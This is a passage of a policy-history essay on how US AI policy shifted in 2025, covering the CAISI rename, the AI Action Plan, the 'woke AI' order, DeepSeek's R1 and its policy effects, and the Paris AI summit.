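In January, lawyers at DLA Piper (2025) thought that keeping the workings of frontier models from foreign adversaries might be "a rare area of common ground" between Biden and Trump. But the Commerce Department dropped Biden's diffusion rule 48 hours before companies had to comply, the research firm Kharon reported. Officials stopped enforcing the rule while they prepared to cancel and replace it, according to The Washington Times (2025). The department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged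 relations with other countries (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025). The chip industry had strongly opposed the rule.

The same week, the department issued new guidance aimed more narrowly at China. Replacing the whole rule proved difficult. Freifeld of Reuters reported in spring 2026 that the administration had withdrawn a later planned rule, and that people familiar with a draft had found it burdensome too.

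The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to preserve the American lead over China, but they disagreed about how to do it. The diffusion rule was meant to protect that lead, so its repeal complicates the claim that competition with China drove the whole change of policy. Trump's officials argued that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

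On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress had never passed the bill that would have given the institute a legal basis, so he could probably have closed it instead. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is a poor description of the institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to stop a release.

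Much of the work continued. CAISI would stay inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangers to national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention models that deceive people or escape human control, which Biden's order had listed as dangers.

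CAISI was also told to compare American and foreign systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last task is unusual for a testing body, because it required CAISI to oppose some of the laws of governments whose officials had worked with the institute on common safety tests.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie is more accurate about the testing programme, and Carvao about the institute's purpose. Because Lutnick kept the programme, the new name mostly changed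 the institute's emphasis, though the instruction about foreign regulation did change policy.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July, 181 days after Trump had asked for it. The plan carries the names of Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. They began by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared this race to the space race. Trump presented the plan at an event hosted by venture capitalists, where, according to CIO Dive, he said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. He also signed three related orders, on data centres, exports and government purchases.

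The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, most of which needed further action before they changed the law. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classifies it, like Biden's order, as applying mainly to government rather than companies. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

The innovation pillar begins with proposals to loosen regulation. Officials would ask businesses and the public which federal rules held AI back, and the budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, would review the investigations it had opened under Biden. It would also review its existing settlements and court orders, and try to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

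The AI Action Plan put pressure on states through federal funding. Agencies with discretionary AI-related funds were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and give less where its rules might make the funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI laws interfered with its work. Under the plan, Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but the plan did not define a prudent law, so a state could not know in advance whether its own laws would reduce its funding. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the funding threat could alienate Republicans who valued the independence of states.

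The advisers favoured open-weight models more than many officials had in 2023. They valued these models because start-ups could adapt them freely and organisations with sensitive data could run them on their own machines. They also thought the models had "geostrategic value", since the most widely used ones might become world standards. The practical measures were modest: better access to computing power for academics and start-ups, and meetings to encourage small businesses to use the models. Developers still decided whether to release a model openly, as they had under Biden.

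America's AI Action Plan also called for faster adoption of AI, and said that hospitals and other large organisations were slow to take it up. It blamed distrust, complicated regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The last of these is an argument for some rules, which is slightly at odds with the plan's demand to remove them. The plan proposed that NIST help industries write national standards, and that companies be allowed to test products under the supervision of regulators.

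The infrastructure pillar is mainly about building data centres and power stations quickly. Agencies would exempt many data-centre projects from full environmental review, speed up permits under the clean air and water laws, and offer federal land. To supply the electricity, the government would keep existing power plants from closing early and favour new sources such as nuclear and geothermal. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio pointed out that China had expanded its grid rapidly while American capacity had stagnated since the 1970s. They promised to reject "radical climate dogma" and wanted to keep adversaries' equipment out of the new facilities.

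Under the third pillar, American companies would form groups to sell foreign governments complete packages of chips, models, software and applications. Trump started the programme the same day. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) still requires these packages to comply with export controls. The plan would tighten some of those controls by using location checks to find smuggled chips and by restricting components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines. If allies sold China what American firms could not, the United States could respond with tariffs.

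### Safety work in the plan

The plan includes more safety research than its title suggests. The advisers acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They proposed a programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), controlling AI systems, and making models harder to trick. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they gave a military reason for this work, which is that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. A scientist worried about losing control of AI could want the same research.

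CAISI would work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The advisers expected these dangers to appear first in American models, because the United States was ahead, and thought the tests would show what capabilities adversaries would soon have. They also wanted the government to recruit leading AI researchers, hold meetings on testing methods at least twice a year, and prepare emergency teams for AI system failures.

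The plan's strictest safety proposal concerned biology. Companies that make DNA to order can unknowingly supply parts of a dangerous virus. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers, and it called for enforcing this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The requirement would bind laboratories and, indirectly, their suppliers, but not AI developers.

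The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, was "particularly excited" about the plan's national-security tests and interpretability work, while Tech Policy Press described the plan as a deepening split from Biden's focus on safety. Both descriptions are fair. The government would learn more about how models work and what they can do, but it would depend on developers to give it access. Biden's order had required developers to hand over the results of their own tests. The plan did not replace that requirement, although Trump returned to AI and security in June 2026 with an order announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

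### The dispute over "woke AI"

One of the three orders of 23 July added requirements for AI companies. *Executive Order 14319* (White House, 2025) required agencies to buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that were truthful and ideologically neutral. In it, Trump called diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". His examples were a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in pictures, one that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and one that said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

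At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order's text was much milder. It covered only what the government buys, and in it Trump wrote that officials should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. A supplier could satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing the standing instructions or specifications that shaped its model's answers, and the budget office could exempt national-security systems. A supplier that broke the rule and didn't fix the problem could lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal.

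The first example is a real defect, because a picture of the American founders with the wrong faces is inaccurate. Neutrality is harder to judge, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Trump named DEI as a dogma but gave no example from the right, so a cautious company might correct its models only for left-wing bias. Companies also sell versions of the same models to private customers, so changes they make for the government could reach those customers too.

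The administration was willing to set conditions for AI developers on subjects it cared about, including political bias, so the order doesn't fit a simple account of deregulation. The Action Plan also proposes that CAISI check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and that NIST delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

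### Reasons other than China

Republicans often suspected that "AI safety" was a polite name for liberal social policy. Kraus quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, accusing an AI policy group in April 2025 of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship about race and gender. Lutnick's remark about censorship expressed the same suspicion. The suspicion had some basis, because Biden's order covered civil rights and the G7 code mentions misinformation and climate change, but it did not justify stopping companies from reporting on biological weapons.

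Kraus thinks this aversion may have made the administration suspicious of every discussion of AI risk in international meetings. Its domestic policy was more selective. The Action Plan removes social topics from official guidance but keeps the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, so officials could evidently tell the two apart, although they had revoked both in January.

A second motive was anger at foreign rules for American technology companies. Within days of taking office, Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation", and in February he threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or rules harmed American firms. Vice President JD Vance made a similar complaint in Paris that month. CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation follows from this motive, as does the Action Plan's criticism of the UN, the G7 and other bodies for "burdensome regulations"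 and vague codes of conduct. The motive helps to explain American diplomacy, but not the revocation of Order 14110, which was a domestic measure.

The administration was also cutting regulation generally. Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with orders on clean cars, climate-related financial risk and the way agencies review new rules. On 31 January he signed a general order on deregulation, which the Action Plan later used as the basis for its review of federal rules. Under the plan, the programme that subsidises American chip factories would also lose "extraneous policy requirements". The administration might have made many of the same changes to policy on any technology that Biden had begun to regulate.

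Officials were open about their interest in competition. "Winning the AI Race is non-negotiable," Rubio said in a press release from the White House (2025). In the same release, Sacks also spoke of protecting workers and avoiding "Orwellian uses of AI".

### What changed with the president

Both administrations were trying to stay ahead of China, so comparing Trump's policies with Biden's last measures can separate the effect of a new president from the effect of competition with China.

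| Subject | Biden, by January 2025 | Trump, by the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for countries outside the close allies and China | Capped for most countries | No caps in force; sales of full AI packages encouraged |
| Data centres | Federal land, with conditions on labour and American chips | Federal land, with lighter environmental review |
| Open-weight models | Exempt from the new export limits | Encouraged |
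| Government tests of frontier models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Reports from developers of very large models | Required by executive order | Not required |
| Bias | Civil rights among the aims of AI policy | DEI to come out of official guidance; "neutral" models for government |

Biden and Trump were closest on data centres, open-weight models and voluntary testing. They differed most on reporting duties and social policy, where Democrats and Republicans had disagreed before the election. The change of government can explain why Biden's administration required reports and Trump's did not, but the desire to beat China can't by itself, because both administrations shared it. Trump had promised in 2023 to revoke Biden's AI order, did so on his first day and justified it with complaints he also made about Biden's policies on other subjects.

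This is strong evidence about the revocation but weaker evidence about the other changes. Chip companies had lobbied against the diffusion rule, and a Democratic president might also have softened it under pressure from them and from countries that faced caps. A change of president also does not explain why Trump's advisers held their views, which the investors and companies around them may have partly shaped.

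The official language changed during Trump's first six months back in office. Neither of his January orders on AI mentions China, nor does the AI passage of the 2024 Republican platform. By July his advisers had organised their whole AI plan around a race, with China as the rival in its sections on electricity, international standards and the testing of foreign models. Trump was president throughout, so the change of president does not explain this shift.

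## DeepSeek's R1 and its effect on policy

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave American politicians a specific rival to talk about between Trump's January orders on AI and his Action Plan of July 2025. The Hangzhou firm, backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on 20 January, the day Trump took office. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 model in mathematics, anyone could download it, and press reports put its cost at under $6 million. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any American company had before.

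R1 is the best-known surprise in AI capabilities from this period, though it surprised investors more than specialists. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, wrote that people who followed the field had expected it.

### From V3 to R1

R1 was built on V3, a model DeepSeek had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, but it saves a great deal of computation by using only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, a design called mixture of experts. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well on standard tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

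DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. OpenAI had shown with o1, previewed in September 2024, that models solve harder problems when they write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The researchers began with an experiment called R1-Zero. They gave the model problems in mathematics, programming and logic that a computer could mark, and had it write 16 answers to each. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another for keeping the working separate from the result. The program then scored each answer against the others in its group:

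score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, measured in standard deviations from the average. Training then makes text like that in the correct answers more likely and text like that in the wrong ones less likely. The researchers did not show the model how to reason, and they avoided using a second AI model to mark this work because a model in training can learn to exploit a marker's mistakes.

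After 10,400 rounds of this, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had grown much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start, as the model rechecked its steps more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples and finished with training meant to make it helpful and harmless.

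DeepSeek's own comparison, in per cent, shows how close R1 came to the American models:

| Test | R1 | OpenAI o1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 38.8 | 50.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 | 38.2 | 28.4 |

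In DeepSeek's comparison, R1 was level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and software repair but behind it in science and well behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took the o1 figures from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to use from mainland China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, gave a similar assessment on television, calling R1 comparable to o1 and putting the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

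### What the $5.6 million paid for

The famous cost figure is for V3, although many reports attached it to R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the total hours its chips had run by $2, the assumed hourly rental price of one Nvidia H800 chip. It did not publish the equivalent figures for R1 until September 2025.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
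| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

Together the two models' costs come to about $5.9 million. The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from V3's size and training data that training needed about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to DeepSeek's figure.

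The training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 covers only the final training runs, priced as if the chips were rented. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeated a press report that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he valued at around $1 billion. He argued that, if the report was right, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. Outside estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

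The fair comparison is between the costs of final training runs. Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet about a year earlier had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of two, so a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much. If Sonnet had cost $40 million, the expected cost would be $5 million, and DeepSeek would have roughly matched the trend. This result depends heavily on the fourfold rate. A 2020 paper by Amodei's team had estimated that costs fell only 1.68-fold a year, though it left out several sources of savings, and at that rate V3 would be unusually cheap. Amodei also had a commercial reason to play down a competitor, but he acknowledged that the engineering was impressive and that no Chinese company had previously been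 the first to show such a saving.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any US company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 19% at Broadcom and more than 15% in the American shares of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Investors feared that if good models needed far fewer chips, technology companies had ordered too many.

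This was a strange moment to panic, because DeepSeek had published the V3 figure a month earlier and R1 had been out for a week. The reasoning was also doubtful, because when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total demand rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and it happened with coal after James Watt improved the steam engine. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". A year later, in *DeepSought*, Siegler recalled the predictions of a burst bubble and a Chinese victory, and described the episode as "more of a hiccup". But the fall in share price brought a technical release to the attention of politicians and others who do not read technical reports.

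### Four conclusions from one model

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a supporter of Trump, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) helped to spread the phrase. The Soviet Union beat the United States into space with the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and Washington responded with an expensive public programme, so the comparison is a better argument for government spending than for deregulation. The people who used it disagreed about what to do.

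Opponents of AI regulation used R1 to argue for cutting it. On the day of the crash, Sacks wrote that R1 showed Trump had been "right to rescind the Biden EO", because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's firm, wrote in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (2025) that Biden had tried to limit computing power and bar open-source AI, and that winning the race required "low regulatory burdens".

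Sacks and Rampell disagreed about Chinese regulation. Sacks thought it obvious that China would not restrict its own companies, but Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for them. Rampell thought Chinese regulation was so heavy that it had nearly ended the creation of start-ups. If he is right, R1 came from the more regulated country, so its success is weak evidence for deregulation.

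They also misdescribed Biden's order. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not ban open models or cap computing power. Training V3 took about 3% of that threshold, so an American company training the same model would have had nothing to report. R1 is therefore poor evidence that the order held anyone back, but better evidence against relying on compute thresholds, since a model this capable also fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25. That supports part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a law covering only the most expensive models could miss dangerous cheaper ones.

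Amodei drew nearly the opposite conclusion and argued for tighter export controls. He said that laboratories spend whatever they save on efficiency on training better models, so cheaper training does not reduce their demand for chips. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth, so controls could still determine whether China also had such systems. He wanted the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still allowed.

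*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argued that the controls were backfiring. It claimed that Chinese engineers had learned to use chips efficiently because they were short of them, while American engineers had little reason to. It argued that the United States should try to outrun China through investment and light regulation instead of "tripping up rivals".

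The disagreement is about whether a shortage of chips caused DeepSeek's savings. Brookings's view is supported by the company's admission that access to chips was its main bottleneck, and by the effort its engineers put into speeding up communication between chips. On the other side, American laboratories were cutting costs quickly without any shortage, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10% to 15%. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore an early and weak test of the controls, and it could not show whether they worked.

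Some saw R1 as a reason to support open-weight models. Andreessen called it "a profound gift to the world" because DeepSeek had released it openly. Rampell found it ironic that American companies were rushing to copy a Chinese open model after Americans had worried that China would copy theirs. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, making it the most popular open-weight model there, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Itamar Friedman, who runs the Israeli start-up Qodo, thought Washington should put more money into academia and smaller companies, since leading research no longer seemed to need enormous clusters of chips.

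This argument is strong on economics but barely covers safety. DeepSeek's own paper acknowledges that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that anyone who downloads the model could remove its protections with further training. A government can encourage open models and still want them tested before release.

One response to R1 was to accept that no lead in AI would last. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a House subcommittee that a cold war over AI would benefit nobody, because people find ways to do things "differently, cheaper, and better" (quoted in NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*). Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) described an opening for Britain and the EU, since DeepSeek had shown that it was "possible to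 do more with less". If a competitor can catch up within months for a fraction of the cost, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead.

Amodei had already argued against this view. Because teaching models to reason was so new, he wrote, early gains cost almost nothing and several companies could keep pace for a while. He expected the gap to reopen once labs were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on this training. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, told Meyer that nobody yet knew whether being a fast follower would remain a good strategy.

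### Did DeepSeek change any decisions?

R1 cannot explain the repeal of Biden's order, which Trump had promised in late 2023 and signed on the day DeepSeek released the model. Before the market fell, Trump had also ordered the Action Plan and announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project. Sacks cited R1 in support of the repeal a week after Trump signed it.

Trump's reaction did not suggest that R1 had changed his view of the stakes. He called it "a wake-up call for our industries" but welcomed cheaper AI, saying "I view that as a positive, as an asset", according to Business Standard. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called it "a very good development". Lobbyists could not tell what he would do next. ML Strategies, a consulting firm in Washington, wrote in a memo that DeepSeek might lead him to tighten Biden's chip controls,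 loosen them or leave them alone.

Members of Congress were more alarmed. On 16 April 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China published a report, "DeepSeek Unmasked". The committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) presents the company as a serious threat to national security. According to HSToday's summary, the committee found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through a company linked to the Chinese military, altered answers to suit the Communist Party, and reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the United States barred China from buying. The committee also thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had unlawfully trained its model on the outputs of American models.

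Some of these charges are better supported than others. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered the H800s used to train R1 before the restrictions took effect, but that does not account for every chip DeepSeek may own. DeepSeek told reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but admitted that V3's training data included web pages containing answers those models had generated. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but said that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek had not needed to copy.

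The committee recommended wider export controls, and that month the Trump administration began to require licences for selling H20s to China, exposing Nvidia to a $5.5 billion loss. DeepSeek is more likely to have changed this decision than any other. H20 sales to China had been legal under Biden, and Amodei had named the chip in January as the next gap to close. The committee's report probably came too late to be the cause, since it appeared as the Commerce Department was imposing the new restrictions, according to Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025). Washington had also been tightening chip controls since 2022 and might have restricted the H20 anyway. In either case, the licence requirement was a new restriction, so it cannot help explain why the government withdrew safety measures.

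A month later the same administration dropped Biden's diffusion rule, which would have capped chip sales to most other countries. Trager had expected Trump to keep the rule because it would give him leverage over governments that wanted more chips. PC Gamer reported that around that time Sacks still put China only three to six months behind and used the narrow gap to argue for less regulation. Officials who believed the race with China was close could therefore favour tighter controls in April and looser ones in May.

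DeepSeek probably had some influence on what the government tested. In June the Commerce Secretary told the renamed safety institute, CAISI, to look for backdoors in adversaries' models, and the Action Plan proposed checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Both tasks address concerns similar to the committee's complaints about DeepSeek, and they became more urgent once many Americans were using a Chinese model.

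People arguing over regulation mostly used R1 to support a case they were already making. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticised Biden's order well before R1, cited DeepSeek, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba and Trump's "wake-up call" in testimony to the House Science Committee, which also heard Stoyanovich's warning against a cold war. Andreessen and Horowitz had argued in July 2024 that regulating start-ups endangered American supremacy. R1 made such arguments more persuasive because politicians could now point to a Chinese product that was nearly as good as the best American one. This may partly explain why China, absent from Trump's AI orders in January 2025, was so prominent in his plan that July.

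With safety out of favour in Washington, campaigners for AI safety adapted too. In February 2025, some of them told Tech Brew, for its article *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, that their proposals would help the United States compete. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund recommended chip export controls and support for American chipmaking as safety measures. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute paired preventing catastrophes with "strategic advantage over China".

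## The Paris summit and the change in other governments

France hosted the third international AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. It was called the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called the first one, at Bletchley, the AI Safety Summit. The leaders in Paris talked mostly about investment. The French had started work on a broader agenda before the US election, so the change did not begin with Trump's victory.

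### A French agenda

France began planning the summit well before Trump's election, as Kraus points out. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French chairs of its working group on AI governance, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group included 29 states and seven technology companies and met for seven months before the summit. It must therefore have started by the summer of 2024. The group covered technical standards and ethics guidelines as well as safety. Some governments had asked for that breadth. Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* (2026), an essay very critical of the technology industry, describes poorer countries at the Seoul summit in May 2024 as wanting innovation and inclusion on the Paris agenda.

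The largest announcements were investments. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion programme for Europe. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) breaks that figure down into €50 billion of public funds and €150 billion that companies pledged to invest over five years. Macron also promised simpler European rules, because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world".

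Safety researchers felt pushed aside. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, says that companies had to present their safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Delegates discussed the new International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had welcomed at Bletchley, in a back room. From the opening address on, they heard that existential risk was science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that there was little talk of present-day harms either.

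### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

Vance began by saying that the administration would keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States, running on American chips, and that it wanted to be other countries' "partner of choice". He warned those countries that cheap technology from authoritarian states would chain them to "an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment.

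Vance's second point was that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His main examples, the EU's Digital Services Act and the GDPR, are laws about online content and privacy rather than AI. He said that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that".

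He also argued against regulation on the grounds that the people who ask for safety rules are often companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whom a rule would benefit. This was a fair question when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but it fitted 2025 less well. OpenAI had since opposed SB 1047, and in Paris Altman dismissed the need for further restrictions in Europe, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by contrast, called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted AI's risks to be central to the next one.

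Vance's third point was that American AI must stay free of ideological bias, and he cited an image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. His fourth was that AI would make workers more productive and "never replace human beings", though several AI companies were trying to build systems that could replace human workers.

The best-known line of Vance's speech is that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He contrasted this with building power plants and chip factories, and near the end he said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window". Those remarks were a change of emphasis, but his warning about American companies had more force because Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules the same month. Vance had also suggested that the United States might rethink its commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's platform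 X.

### Who signed the statement, and who refused

Fifty-eight countries signed the summit's closing statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). China, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada were among them. They promised to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, and make AI sustainable "for people and the planet". They also launched a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed a new observatory on AI's energy use.

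The signatories in Paris agreed on much less about dangerous models than governments had at the two earlier summits. At Bletchley, governments had warned of catastrophic harm and of losing control of AI, and at Seoul they had agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. The Paris signatories praised both summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, but added none of their own on testing. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was the one to "information integrity", which roughly means misinformation. That promise was unlikely to win an American signature, because Vance had just attacked European efforts to police misinformation.

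The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's statement. Tom Wells, a spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer, said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. He said the British decision was "not about the U.S."

The American reasons are less certain. RUSI reports that observers widely guessed Trump's officials disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. The Times had reported on the summit's first day that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Of these, the final text omits only existential risk, which the French may have left out anyway. It refers to UN resolutions and to talks on AI and the environment. Vance's speech can't have shaped the text, because EU governments had received it by 7 February (Council of the EU, *Statement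 on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

If these accounts are right, the British government wanted more on security, and the American government wanted less on social and environmental policy.

### New Delhi

A year later, both governments endorsed the declaration of the next summit, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations, including China, and the number later rose to 91. They could agree partly because the declaration required so little of them. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research. AI companies made two separate commitments, which were also voluntary.

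This makes Britain's explanation for not signing in Paris harder to accept. If the government refused in 2025 mainly because the text was vague, it had a similar reason to refuse in 2026. Both decisions are easier to explain if British ministers did not want to side against Washington, though the wording on security may also have improved enough to satisfy them.

At the summit, India also joined Japan, South Korea, the UK and Israel in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supplies and counter Chinese AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States was thus willing to sign general principles alongside China while organising its allies against China on chips.

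### The G7, NATO and Munich

The change in tone went well beyond the summits. Kraus compared the G7 leaders' statement of June 2025, which did not contain the word "safety", with the group's earlier documents on AI. The first mention of AI was in an address by the French president François Mitterrand in 1982, and almost nothing followed until 2016. Over the next few years, ministers and leaders wrote mainly about AI's benefits, though in 2018 they promised to encourage companies to deal with safety, bias and misuse. After ChatGPT was released, the G7 issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, which listed many dangers. In 2024 the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Even a G7 paper on AI in tourism that year had several pages on risks.

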